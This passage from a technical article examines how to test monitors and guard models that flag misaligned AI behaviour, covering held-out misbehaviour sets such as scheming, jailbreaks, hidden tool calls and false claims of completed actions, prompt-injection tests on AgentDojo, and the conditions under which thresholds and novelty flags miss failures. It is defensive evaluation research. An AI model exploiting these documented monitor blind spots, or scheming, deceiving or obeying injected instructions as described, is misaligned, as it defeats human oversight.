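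Their choice of activations probably makes this worse. The Mahalanobis distance worked best on the guard model's activations at the last token, which feed directly into its verdict and are the only ones computed from the entire conversation. Averaging over all tokens, or using the base model before guard training, gave smaller gains. But guard training shapes the last token's activations to separate safe from unsafe, so distinctions irrelevant to that separation are most likely to disappear there.

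Perplexity can miss unusual behaviour because it is averaged over the whole conversation. When Feng and colleagues coloured each token by how surprising it was, much of the flattery in a sycophantic reply stood out. In another conversation, a user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator. Only a few of those tokens were surprising, and the average hid them. A flag based on the most surprising stretch instead of the average might catch more such cases, but it would also fire on unusual names and typing errors. Feng and colleagues did not test this kind of flag.

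### More varied training instead of a flag

Another response to these failures is to train the guard model on more kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues added the held-out sets to its training in two ways. For the *all-but-one* test, they trained one guard model on the original data and six of the failure types, then tested it on the seventh. For the *union* test, they trained six guard models, each with one of those six types added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models flagged it.

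The union test is a control for similarity between the sets. Both approaches benefit if one of the six types happens to resemble the seventh. Only the all-but-one model can learn something from the combination, so a higher score for it suggests that variety itself helps. With Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreaks** | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
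| **Missing tools** | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| **Hidden tool calls** | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| **Insecure code** | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| **Scheming** | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| **Extreme sycophancy** | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| **Controlling** | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly helped detect scheming and hidden tool calls, but made little difference elsewhere. Detection of scheming improved on all six base models, but detection of hidden tool calls did not improve on every model. On the largest Qwen model, the all-but-one version caught 7.3% of the lies about missing tools, while the union caught 27.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

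The comparison is somewhat unfair to the all-but-one model. Each guard model in the union has its own 1% false positive rate, so the six together could raise false alarms on up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, and allowing more false positives raises recall. The benefit of variety may therefore be greater than the table shows.

The all-but-one models also had higher average recall over the seven types than the original guard model with both flags (51.8% versus 39.2%). Some of that advantage comes from training on related failures, such as the other set of lies about tools, and a developer facing a new kind of failure might have nothing similar to train on. The flags did better on jailbreaks and about equally well on sycophancy and controlling. Feng and colleagues did not report results for the all-but-one models with flags added, the combination developers would most want to know about.

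### Harmless conversations in Swahili

On the machine-translated Swahili conversations, which were all harmless, the alarm rates differed greatly between methods:

| Method | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| **Guard model** | 0.0% |
| **+ certainty rating** | 1.1% |
| **+ perplexity** | 10.9% |
| **+ Mahalanobis** | 98.4% |
| **+ perplexity and Mahalanobis** | 97.8% |
| **+ Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples** | 7.6% |

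The perplexity flag achieved nearly three-quarters of the Mahalanobis flag's gain on held-out misbehaviour and raised about a ninth as many alarms on Swahili text. Every threshold was set for 1% false positives on familiar conversations, so the false-positive rates there didn't show this difference.

The repair in the last row changed only the centre and covariance used for the Mahalanobis distance, not the guard model. Average recall on misbehaviour stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have confirmed that the conversations are harmless.

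So few examples can have such a large effect because the covariance is very sensitive to distant points. Suppose 10,000 English conversations define what is familiar, and Swahili ones lie 100 standard deviations away in one direction. In 3,600 dimensions, an English conversation is typically at a distance of 60 and a Swahili one at about 117. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the 10,000 makes the variance in that direction about 21 times as large, which reduces the next Swahili conversation's distance to about 64.

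The same change would also bring a lie told in Swahili closer to the centre. The unchanged recall of 44.8% can't show whether this happened, because none of the seven failure sets is in Swahili. The repair shows that a developer can easily stop the flag from firing on one kind of novelty, but not whether the guard model works in Swahili.

After the repair, the flag stays quiet on most Swahili conversations, so an operator would rely on the guard model for them. The developer should therefore measure the guard model's recall in Swahili before adding the 20 examples. If recall holds up, Swahili belongs in the validated range and the repair is right. If recall falls, the original flag was correct to fire on 98.4% of the conversations, and the repair removes a warning the operator needs.

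## Scoring whether the flag fires where accuracy falls

As the Swahili example shows, the tester has to score the flag against the detector's mistakes. Many published tests instead score novelty flags on how well they separate familiar data from unfamiliar data. This is easier because the tester already knows which data set each case came from, but it doesn't measure whether the flag fires on the cases the detector gets wrong.

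### Recognising novelty is the wrong target

Guérin and colleagues define the alternative, out-of-model-scope detection, for any classifier. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's answer for an input *x*, and Ω(*x*) the correct answer. The classifier's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

A perfect monitor accepts every input inside D_f and rejects every input outside it. A perfect novelty detector instead accepts every input drawn from the training distribution and rejects all others. For a misalignment detector, *f*(*x*) is the verdict and Ω(*x*) is the verified label. Retraining the detector changes its scope, so the tester has to score the flag again, even if the data stay the same.

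Novelty also has no clear boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but there is no way to tell from the images which step is the first unfamiliar one. One definition they consider calls a set of images out of distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold fixed in advance. They set this definition aside because it applies to sets rather than single images, but it is what a tester needs for held-out groups.

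To find out how much a perfect novelty detector would help, they simulated one by using the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones, making 27 data sets, and ran two networks on each. Of the nine unfamiliar collections, three contained new classes of object, three contained familiar images brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered by an attacker to fool the classifier.

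Even when the unfamiliar images came from new classes, so the classifier got all of them wrong, the detector's median recall of the classifier's errors was below 0.93 because it missed the errors on familiar images. On altered images, recall was lower still and the detector also rejected many correct answers.

These recall figures depend on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier is 93% accurate on 10,000 familiar images, and the tester adds 10,000 images of new classes, all of which it gets wrong. The classifier makes 10,700 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of them, or 93%. If the tester adds only 1,000 new images, the detector catches 1,000 of 1,700 errors, or 59%. Unfamiliar cases are usually rare in ordinary use, so a test with equal numbers of familiar and new images overstates the recall of a novelty flag.

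The altered images are a better guide to misalignment detection than images from new classes. A conversation in a new language is still either safe or unsafe, and the detector may well classify it correctly, whereas a classifier with no label for frogs cannot classify a frog correctly.

The choice of target also changed which monitor looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across all 54 combinations of data set and network. One called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most classifier errors, but it did not stand out when they scored the monitors on detecting novelty. Before fitting this monitor, they tried removing the training images that the classifier had got wrong. This raised average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision, the share of rejected answers that were errors, stayed at 0.68. The equivalent for a misalignment flag is to leave the detector's known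 mistakes out of the data that define what is familiar.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They require a test to use the classifier's actual failures as its labels, cover many sources of failure, and score every method on one measure that also counts any effect the method has on the classifier's accuracy.

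No method tested this way beat a simple baseline across the whole range of failures. The baseline was the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer. On one image collection, a Mahalanobis flag beat the baseline on new classes, scoring 219 to the baseline's 238 on a measure of undetected error where lower is better. The flag did worse on unfamiliar members of known classes, scoring 158 to the baseline's 70.

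A tester should include the detector's own confidence as a baseline flag, which any more complicated flag should at least beat. The baseline may do badly, since the prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested were almost fully confident when they missed an attack.

### Scoring single cases

Suppose a detector judges ten conversations and gets three wrong. The tester sorts the ten by flag score, from most familiar to least, and finds the errors in fourth, eighth and tenth place.

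*AUROC for detector error* is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher flag score than a randomly chosen right one. The wrong verdict scores higher in 16 of the 21 possible pairs of one wrong and one right verdict, so the AUROC is 0.76.

This measure ignores how many errors the detector makes, which matters when a flag changes the detector. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to predict a classifier's errors. On two image collections, it had a higher AUROC for error than a method based on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the results. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it left fewer undetected errors overall on those collections.

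Rounding can distort the AUROC too. Very confident probabilities can all round to exactly 1, which erases their ranking. For one network, Jaeger and colleagues found that storing scores with 32 bits instead of 64 lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.95 to 0.86. Testers can avoid this by saving raw scores before converting them to probabilities.

The *risk-coverage curve* takes the detector's accuracy into account. Coverage is the share of verdicts the operator accepts, starting with the most familiar cases, and risk is the error rate among those verdicts. In the example, risk is zero for the first three conversations, 25% for the first four, and 30% for all ten. The area under the curve is the average risk over the ten steps, 0.15. A flag that ordered the conversations at random would average 0.30.

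The area depends heavily on the first few cases. If the error in fourth place moves to first, the area rises to 0.34, which is worse than random, although the AUROC is still 0.62. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, identify this problem and propose counting undetected errors as a share of all cases, not just the accepted ones. If *a* is the detector's accuracy and *A* is the AUROC for error, the new area is:

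(1 − *A*) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

In the example, the new measure rises only from 0.095 to 0.125 when the error moves, and a random flag scores 0.15. In practice, switching to the new measure changed the three best methods on five of the six image collections that Traub and colleagues examined. In one comparison, the worse method scored better on the original area because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. A tester with doubtful labels should therefore be especially wary of the original area.

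Both areas count missed misbehaviour and false alarms as the same kind of error. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are misaligned, and the detector misses 50 of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the other 99,900. About 95% of its errors are false alarms, so a flag could get an excellent score without firing on any of the 50 misses.

*Residual miss rate* deals with this by looking only at misaligned cases. It is the share of unmarked misaligned cases that the detector missed. Suppose a group has 200 misaligned cases and the detector misses 100. The flag marks 80 of the 200, including 70 of the misses. The detector missed 30 of the 120 unmarked cases, so the residual miss rate is 25%, compared with 50% without the flag. If the detector misses 15% of misaligned cases inside its validated range, an unmarked "safe" verdict in this group is still less reliable than the operator expects.

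The residual miss rate can mislead when the flag marks almost everything. If the flag marks 190 of the 200 cases and the detector missed five of the other ten, the residual miss rate is still 50%, even though only five cases get past both the flag and the detector. The tester should therefore also report the cases missed by both as a share of all misaligned cases, which is 15% in the first example and 2.5% in the second. A flag that fires on everything would score very well on both measures, so the tester should also report how often the flag fires on harmless cases.

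*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar set of measures for systems such as autonomous vehicles. Safety gain is the benefit of the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to its warnings. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft, which made errors on about 20% of images. A combination of monitors, including novelty and out-of-model-scope monitors, correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Adding monitors raised both safety gain and availability cost, so reporting only the gain would have made every extra monitor look worthwhile.

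### Scoring two signals together

An operator with a detector and a flag has two scores and two thresholds. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, adapt existing measures to this setup. Their system accepts an answer only if the input looks familiar enough and the classifier is confident enough. For each level of coverage, they find the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk, then calculate the area under the resulting curve. A second measure, DS-F1, also uses the best pair of thresholds. It balances the share of accepted answers that are correct against the share of familiar cases that the system accepts and gets right.

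On a large image collection, adding a Mahalanobis score to the classifier's confidence reduced the area from 98 to 77 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones. When they were similar, the area fell only from 241 to 226. This supports the warning from Urrea-Castaño and colleagues against testing a flag only on obviously strange groups.

Because these measures choose the thresholds on the test data, adding a second score can never make them worse. Li, Sha and colleagues checked what happens with thresholds fixed beforehand. They chose thresholds using one unfamiliar collection and tested them on another:

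| | Thresholds fixed beforehand | Thresholds chosen on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| **Best single score** | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| **Two scores** | 26.0 | 31.9 |

(The figures are F1 for a single score and DS-F1 for two, and higher is better.)

The second score still helped, but by only 1.1 points. Fixing the thresholds beforehand, as an operator always has to, lowered the pair's result by 5.9 points. The tester should therefore score the flag at its actual threshold and use the optimised figures only to compare designs.

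Both measures also count every accepted unfamiliar case as an error. This is reasonable for images of new classes, but it would penalise a misalignment flag for not firing on unfamiliar conversations that the detector judges correctly. A tester who uses these measures should instead count an accepted case as an error only when the detector misjudges it.

### Scoring whole groups

The operator's main question is whether the flag fires on the kinds of case where the detector has become unreliable. The tester can answer it with three measures, using the pass marks written down before the test:

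- **Hit rate:** of the groups where the detector failed, the share on which the flag fired often enough.
- **Clearance rate:** of the groups where the detector held up, the share on which the flag stayed quiet enough.
- **Rank correlation:** how closely the order of the groups by accuracy loss matches their order by firing rate.

In the earlier example of a company's guard model, a group counted as failed if recall was below 75% or the false positive rate was above 3%. The flag had to fire on at least 60% of cases in each failed group and at most 5% of cases in any other group.

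Hit rate and clearance rate are only meaningful together, because a flag that always fires has a perfect hit rate and one that never fires has a perfect clearance rate. Both also reduce a continuous drop in performance to a yes or no, so a group with 74% recall counts as a failure and one with 76% does not.

A flag can also score a hit when its warning is useless. Suppose a group has 100 misaligned cases, and the detector catches 50. The flag fires on 60 cases, which is enough for a hit, but these are the 50 that the detector caught and only ten of the 50 it missed. The detector missed all 40 unflagged cases, so the residual miss rate is 100%.

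Rank correlation needs no pass mark. The tester ranks the *n* groups by accuracy loss and again by firing rate, and takes the difference *d* between each group's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The result runs from −1, when the two orders are opposite, to 1, when they are the same. It ignores the size of the differences. A flag that fires on 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2% of cases in three groups with losses of 5, 40 and 80 points has a correlation of 1, even though it almost never fires. If all the groups have similar losses, the correlation mostly reflects noise.

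Pooling the cases from every group into one score gives a much larger sample, but a flag can then score well just by telling data sets apart. Suppose the detector errs on 5% of 1,000 familiar cases and 50% of 1,000 cases from a new environment, and a flag fires on all the new cases and none of the familiar ones. The flag's pooled AUROC for error is 0.78, although it is no better than guessing within either data set. Any feature that identifies the new environment, such as longer transcripts, would score equally well.

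Now the tester adds 1,000 cases from a second new environment, where the detector errs on only 5%, and the flag fires on all of those too. The pooled AUROC is still 0.66, which looks modestly useful. The group measures show the problem. The flag's hit rate is one out of one, but its clearance rate is only one out of two, and the group it cleared was the familiar one. The tester should report familiar data on a separate line, so that an easy success there cannot hide needless warnings elsewhere.

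### Re-scoring the MOOD results

The results from Feng and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. The table lists their seven held-out kinds of misbehaviour from the guard model's worst result to its best, for the version built on Gemma 2 9B. All rates in the table come from thresholds that allow 1% false positives on familiar conversations.

| | Guard model's recall | Points gained with Mahalanobis | Relative gain | Share of guard's misses recovered | Certainty rating alone |
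|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insecure code** | 0.0% | 1.8 | Infinite | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| **Missing tools** | 0.6% | 2.1 | 350% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| **Hidden tool calls** | 2.8% | 5.7 | 204% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| **Scheming** | 37.1% | 10.6 | 29% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| **Jailbreaks** | 46.3% | 18.4 | 40% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| **Extreme sycophancy** | 49.9% | 3.9 | 8% | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| **Controlling** | 82.7% | 5.1 | 6% | 29.5% | 4.6% |
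| **Rank correlation with accuracy loss** | | −0.46 | +0.96 | −0.82 | −0.68 |

Feng and colleagues published the figures behind these correlations but did not calculate the correlations themselves. The guard model's recall on familiar misbehaviour was 90.8%, so its accuracy loss runs from 8.1 points on controlling conversations to 90.8 on insecure code. For the points gained, the squared rank differences add up to 82, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 82)/(7 × 48), or −0.46. This means the flag tended to add fewer points where the guard model had lost more accuracy.

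Seven groups provide weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of seven groups would give a correlation at least this far from zero about 30% of the time. The guard model's three worst results are also within three points of each other, and treating them as tied weakens the correlation to −0.33. However, the same calculation gives a negative correlation for all six base models in the study, from −0.46 to −0.81, though these results are not independent because they come from the same seven test sets.

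A more serious limitation is that the gain comes from a combined score, so a separate Mahalanobis flag might still have fired on many of the conversations with insecure code. Feng and colleagues have released their code and data, so another researcher could measure how often the separate flag fires.

They did score one flag alone, the language model's certainty rating, and its firing rate correlated at −0.68 with accuracy loss. The flag fired on 32.4% of familiar misbehaviour, where the guard model worked best, and on no more than 21.2% of any unfamiliar kind. With the largest Qwen model, it fired more often overall, but the correlation was −0.90. The flag seems to respond to conversations that look harmful, which the guard model can already recognise.

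Under the company's pass marks, the guard model fails on six of the seven sets and passes only on controlling conversations. The certainty rating never comes close to a 60% firing rate, so its hit rate is zero out of six. It fires on 4.6% of the controlling conversations, so its clearance rate is one out of one. The seven sets contain no harmless conversations, so they can't be used to measure whether the guard model's false positive rate also rose, or how often the flag would fire on harmless work of the same kind.

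The conclusion reverses with relative gain, whose correlation with accuracy loss is +0.96, but a starting point near zero inflates any relative gain. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the flag helps most where the guard model is weakest. A flag that added exactly two points to every set would help them all equally, yet its relative gain would be 333% on missing tools and 2% on controlling conversations, and the correlation would be +1.

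Points gained have the opposite bias, because a guard model that already catches 82.7% of cases leaves only 17.3 points to gain. The share of the guard model's misses that the combination recovers is less biased at both ends of the table. On this measure, the correlation is −0.82. Adding the flag recovered almost a third of the few controlling conversations the guard model missed, but only about 2% of the missed conversations with insecure code or missing tools.

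### A minimum set of measures

A tester should report the following for every held-out group and for fresh familiar cases, with all thresholds fixed beforehand:

1. The detector's recall and false positive rate, with confidence intervals, and the change in each from familiar cases.
2. The flag's own firing rate, given separately for misaligned and harmless cases.
3. The residual miss rate, and the cases that both the detector and the flag missed as a share of all misaligned cases.

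Across the held-out groups, the tester should add:

4. The hit rate and clearance rate, written as counts such as "four of six", along with the pass marks.
5. The rank correlation between accuracy loss and firing rate, with a table of the values behind it.
6. The same results for a flag based on the detector's own confidence, set to fire equally often on familiar harmless cases.

AUROC for detector error and the two areas are useful for comparing flag designs during development, if the tester calculates them within each group. They should not replace the results at the threshold the operator will use.

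## Testing in agent environments absent from training

All these measures count cases, so when the held-out group is an agent environment, the tester must first decide what counts as one case. An agent may take 40 steps to finish a task, and a flag that scores every step has 40 chances to fire. A benchmark may also run the same task ten times, which gives ten transcripts but only one task. Runs in a new environment may also be longer, and language models used as monitors tend to miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts.

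Few published tests withhold a whole environment. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which trains monitors to warn that an agent is about to fail, reports that their performance on unseen tasks and agents "remains unmeasured". Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did run such a test. The detectors look for customer-service agents that announce a completed action, such as a refund, when the database shows that it never happened. Each range in the table covers three detector designs:

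| Withheld from training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random transcripts | 0.91–0.94 |
| One model family at a time | 0.90–0.91 |
| Whole tasks | 0.83–0.85 |
| A whole service domain | 0.66–0.70 |

Accuracy fell far more in a new domain than with a new model or new tasks, because the detectors relied on vocabulary specific to airlines or shops. The domain result comes from only two tests, one training on airline and testing on retail, and the other the reverse. The benchmark's third domain, telecoms, had 15 false claims in 4,050 runs, too few to measure recall. With 50 to 100 labelled examples per class from the new domain, the simplest detector's AUROC recovered to 0.79–0.83.

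### False alarms per step, per run and per task

Suppose a flag fires on 5% of harmless steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that it fires at least once in a harmless run of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

Gao calculates that this is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for 20.

Steps in a real run are not independent, so the tester can't calculate the false-alarm rate per run from the rate per step. Suppose a flag fires on 50 of the 1,000 steps in 20 harmless runs. It raises a false alarm on 5% of runs if all 50 steps belong to one run, but on every run if they are spread across all 20.

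The tester therefore has to count runs directly. Schirmer and colleagues count a false alarm whenever any step of a safe output crosses the threshold. To set a flag's threshold this way, the tester uses only the highest score from each harmless run.

Even this threshold's false-alarm rate depends on the length of the runs. If the rate is 5% on ten-step runs and the steps are independent, it rises to about 19% on 40-step runs, even though the individual steps are no more unusual.

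Even a low false-alarm rate per action can make false alarms likely over a long run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks a coding agent's actions if they go beyond what the user authorised. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, 100 independent harmless calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic's design makes each block less disruptive by letting the agent try another approach, and it stops for a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. An out-of-range flag could follow a similar rule, but it would then miss a run whose only unfamiliar step is a lie in the final report.

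### Gao's Operational Validity Contract

Besides pass marks, the contract has eight fields that fix what the monitor's results will mean. For a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools, Gao filled them in roughly as follows:

| Field | What it fixes | AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the hidden instruction |
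| **Observability** | What a monitor without activations may read | The conversation up to the tool output containing the attack |
| **Identity** | What may not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| **Timing** | When the monitor produces its score | At the agent's next step, before it acts |
| **Unit** | What counts as one alarm | One task with one attack, attempted ten times |
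| **Comparator** | The baseline to beat | A text classifier combined with forecasts from a larger model |
| **Calibration** | The data and rule that set the threshold | The highest score among safe attempts in each of 100 separate cases |
| **Cost** | What alarms and misses cost | Alarms on safe attempts against catches of unsafe ones, with review time unmeasured |

Changing a field changes the claim. For example, results for ten attempts at each task don't apply to an operator's agent that gets only one.

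The contract also separates three levels of claim:

- **Representation accessibility:** a probe fixed in advance ranks held-out cases well, so the activations contain relevant information.
- **Restricted predictive value:** the probe also improves on a strong monitor that reads the visible text at the same moment.
- **Alarm-policy validity:** a threshold fixed in advance keeps false alarms within the budget and catches enough of the target cases, with enough data to show both.

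An operator needs the third level, and none of Gao's four settings reached it. The table gives results for monitors that combine text and activations. The 5% and 10% settings are thresholds meant to keep false alarms below those rates.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall at 5% setting | Recall at 10% setting | Actual false alarms at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models Under Pressure** | Whether a user's message is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
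| **LASR** | Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| **AgentDojo** | Whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| **ST-WebAgentBench** | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Models Under Pressure and LASR support restricted predictive value, because adding activations to text caught more cases than using text alone. AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench support only representation accessibility. None of the four targets is misalignment in the sense of a model pursuing its own aims, but a detector for that would have the same problems with thresholds.

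On AgentDojo, 75 of the 82 test cases included at least one safe attempt, 38 included at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 included both. A secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the agent's whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. The threshold was the second-highest score among the 100 calibration cases, so two high-scoring safe cases put it above every unsafe attempt in the test.

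Other monitors raised too many false alarms. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, those that read text, activations at the last token, or both flagged 14 or 15 of the 75 safe cases (18.7% to 20.0%). If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Gao had withheld users' tasks but not whole sets of tools, so the excess false alarms occurred even with familiar tools.

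The choice of unit also changed the results. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught five of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case, and two of 38 with ten attempts per case.

### Why a threshold fails

Gao separates three causes of failure, each with a different remedy.

The tester may have too little calibration data. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent groups of tasks with harmless runs for setting the threshold, and Gao's method needs at least 29 for the 10% setting and 59 for the 5% setting. The monitor therefore abstained. Without a threshold it could raise no alarms, so its false alarm rate of zero is not evidence that it works. Fixing this requires harmless runs on more tasks, since repeating the same 23 groups would not help.

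The scores of harmless and target cases may overlap. On Models Under Pressure and LASR, Gao had enough calibration data and false alarms stayed within budget, but recall fell short of the 80% the contract required. More calibration data can't separate overlapping scores, so the tester needs a better monitor. Training the monitor to perform well at low false positive rates may help. When Gao retrained the LASR monitor this way, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1% with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a version trained for the 5% setting did worse than the original.

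The calibration may also fail to carry over to the new cases. On AgentDojo at the 10% setting, the threshold was sound for the calibration tasks but wrong for the test tasks. More data from the calibration tasks would only estimate the same wrong threshold more precisely, so the tester needs harmless runs from the new setting.

### The flag's own false alarms

A novelty flag is especially likely to lose its calibration in a new environment, because even harmless runs there look unfamiliar. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a monitor that works much like such a flag and looks for failures such as loops and repeated tool errors. It learns from healthy runs what an agent's next step usually looks like, adds up its prediction errors as a run continues, and fires if the total is unusually high.

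Dubey fitted the monitor on a Qwen model's runs, then applied it to a Llama model with matching tasks and tools, where it fired on 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527. When Dubey refitted the monitor on the Llama model's own healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. But refitting does not always solve the problem. In a set of 55 runs where the model's output was sampled more randomly, the monitor still fired on 36% of healthy runs after Dubey fitted it on healthy runs from the same set.

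On a benchmark built by another group, the same type of monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a setting meant to give 5% false alarms. In 61% of those failures, the run ended within three steps of going wrong, which left little time for prediction errors to build up. A flag that accumulates evidence can therefore miss nearly all failures in an environment with short runs, even if it does well in environments with long ones.

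An average over environments can hide such differences. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) distinguishes a guarantee about one random example from a new environment from a stronger guarantee about most examples in that environment. A flag could fire on no harmless runs in nine environments and on half of the harmless runs in a tenth. Its average false alarm rate across the ten environments would be 5%, but an operator who moved an agent into the tenth would see a rate of 50%.

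The tester should therefore report each environment separately, with the number of cases. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor's false alarm rate at the 5% setting was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging app Slack. Both figures are based on only two false alarms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for a small Qwen model used as a judge on AgentDojo. Its AUROC was 0.84 on office tasks and 0.44 on Slack tasks, but the Slack figure is based on only five attacks. When an environment has so few cases, the tester should mark it as undecided.

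As in the Swahili test, we can't tell from the false positive rate whether recall has fallen. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, the guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of violations in a curated set but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, while its false positive rate rose from 9% to 10%.

### Abstentions no better than chance

A flag can seem to reduce errors just because it fires often. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied a related problem, wrong answers from agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A monitor withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool output.

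Withholding answers at random also lowers the share of tasks that end in a wrong answer. If an agent is wrong on 55.8% of tasks and a monitor withholds a random 33.5% of answers, the share falls to 55.8% × 66.5%, or 37.1%. Gurram compared the monitor with this baseline, using a simple text match to label the answers:

| Model | Answers withheld | Wrong without monitor | Wrong with monitor | Expected if withheld at random |
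|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 33.5% | 55.8% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 55.3% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 27.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| **Hermes-3-8B** | 13.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

For GPT-4o-mini, only about four of the 23 points gained came from choosing the right answers to withhold. On the three open-weight models, the monitor did no better than chance.

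The advantage on GPT-4o-mini disappeared when Gurram relabelled the model's answers by checking them against the correct tool outputs. The monitor withheld an answer on 186 tasks, and the agent had been wrong on 100 of these in a separate run without the monitor. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall is noise, since two identical GPT-4o-mini runs gave different labels about 15% of the time, but the result does not support the claim that the monitor selects wrong answers.

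The environment had also made the tool-error rule look useful. Gurram's prompts named the tools but did not list their parameters, so agents made many malformed calls. In a replay with the parameters listed, the rule fired on 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than chance. A flag can rely on a similar quirk in the environments used to build it, and the tester will find out only by testing it in environments withheld from that process.

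### Leaving out one environment at a time

For each environment, the tester needs both misaligned and harmless runs. The test follows the outer loop of the nested split, with these additions:

1. Group environments that share tools or come from the same generator, and withhold one group at a time.
2. Set the flag's threshold on the remaining environments, using the highest score from each harmless run. If the agent will retry tasks in deployment, use the highest score from all harmless attempts at a task.
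3. Score each withheld environment separately, counting tasks rather than steps.
4. Compare the flag with one that fires at random equally often. If the flag fires on 60% of misaligned tasks, a random one would mark about 60% of those the detector missed.
5. Refit the flag or reset its threshold with some harmless runs from the withheld environment, then test it on different tasks there. Report this result separately, because an operator entering a new environment starts without those runs.

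The thresholds for the FIBS probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena would fail step 2 because they came from harmless steps in those same environments. Building the detector on synthetic transcripts can keep every realistic environment available for testing. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) developed monitors on 2,000 synthetic runs and tested them only in five separate environments, on 7,500 runs where executable tests determined whether the agent had misbehaved.

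The harmless runs should come from the configuration the operator will use. Dubey lists the sampling temperature, tools and response times among the things that have to match, and the runs should also be as long as real ones. Besides routine successes, they should include runs in which a tool fails and the agent reports the failure honestly. Otherwise, a flag that fires on every error message would appear to detect dishonesty. Some runs should come from the model organism when it behaves well, or from its well-behaved twin, on the same tasks as the misaligned runs. If the flag fires equally often on these and the misaligned runs, it is responding to the environment rather than the misbehaviour, which is still useful if the detector has lost accuracy in that environment.

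The tester should divide these runs by task, using some tasks to refit the flag in step 5 and others to test it. The tester should then score the misaligned runs again because, as with the 20 Swahili examples, refitting on harmless runs to prevent needless warnings may also stop the flag from firing on cases the detector misses.

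## Flagging a new checkpoint of the monitored model

A detector can leave its validated range when developers change the monitored model, even if the agent's tools and the users' requests stay the same. Developers may fine-tune the model, compress it to cut costs or switch to a newer release. Each change introduces a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, but the operator often keeps the old detector and threshold.

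A guard model gives an identical transcript the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it, although a new checkpoint may write different transcripts. A probe can give a new score to an identical prompt. If the update moves the model's activations by Δ*x*, the score of a linear probe with weights *w* changes, before conversion to a probability, by

*w* · Δ*x*

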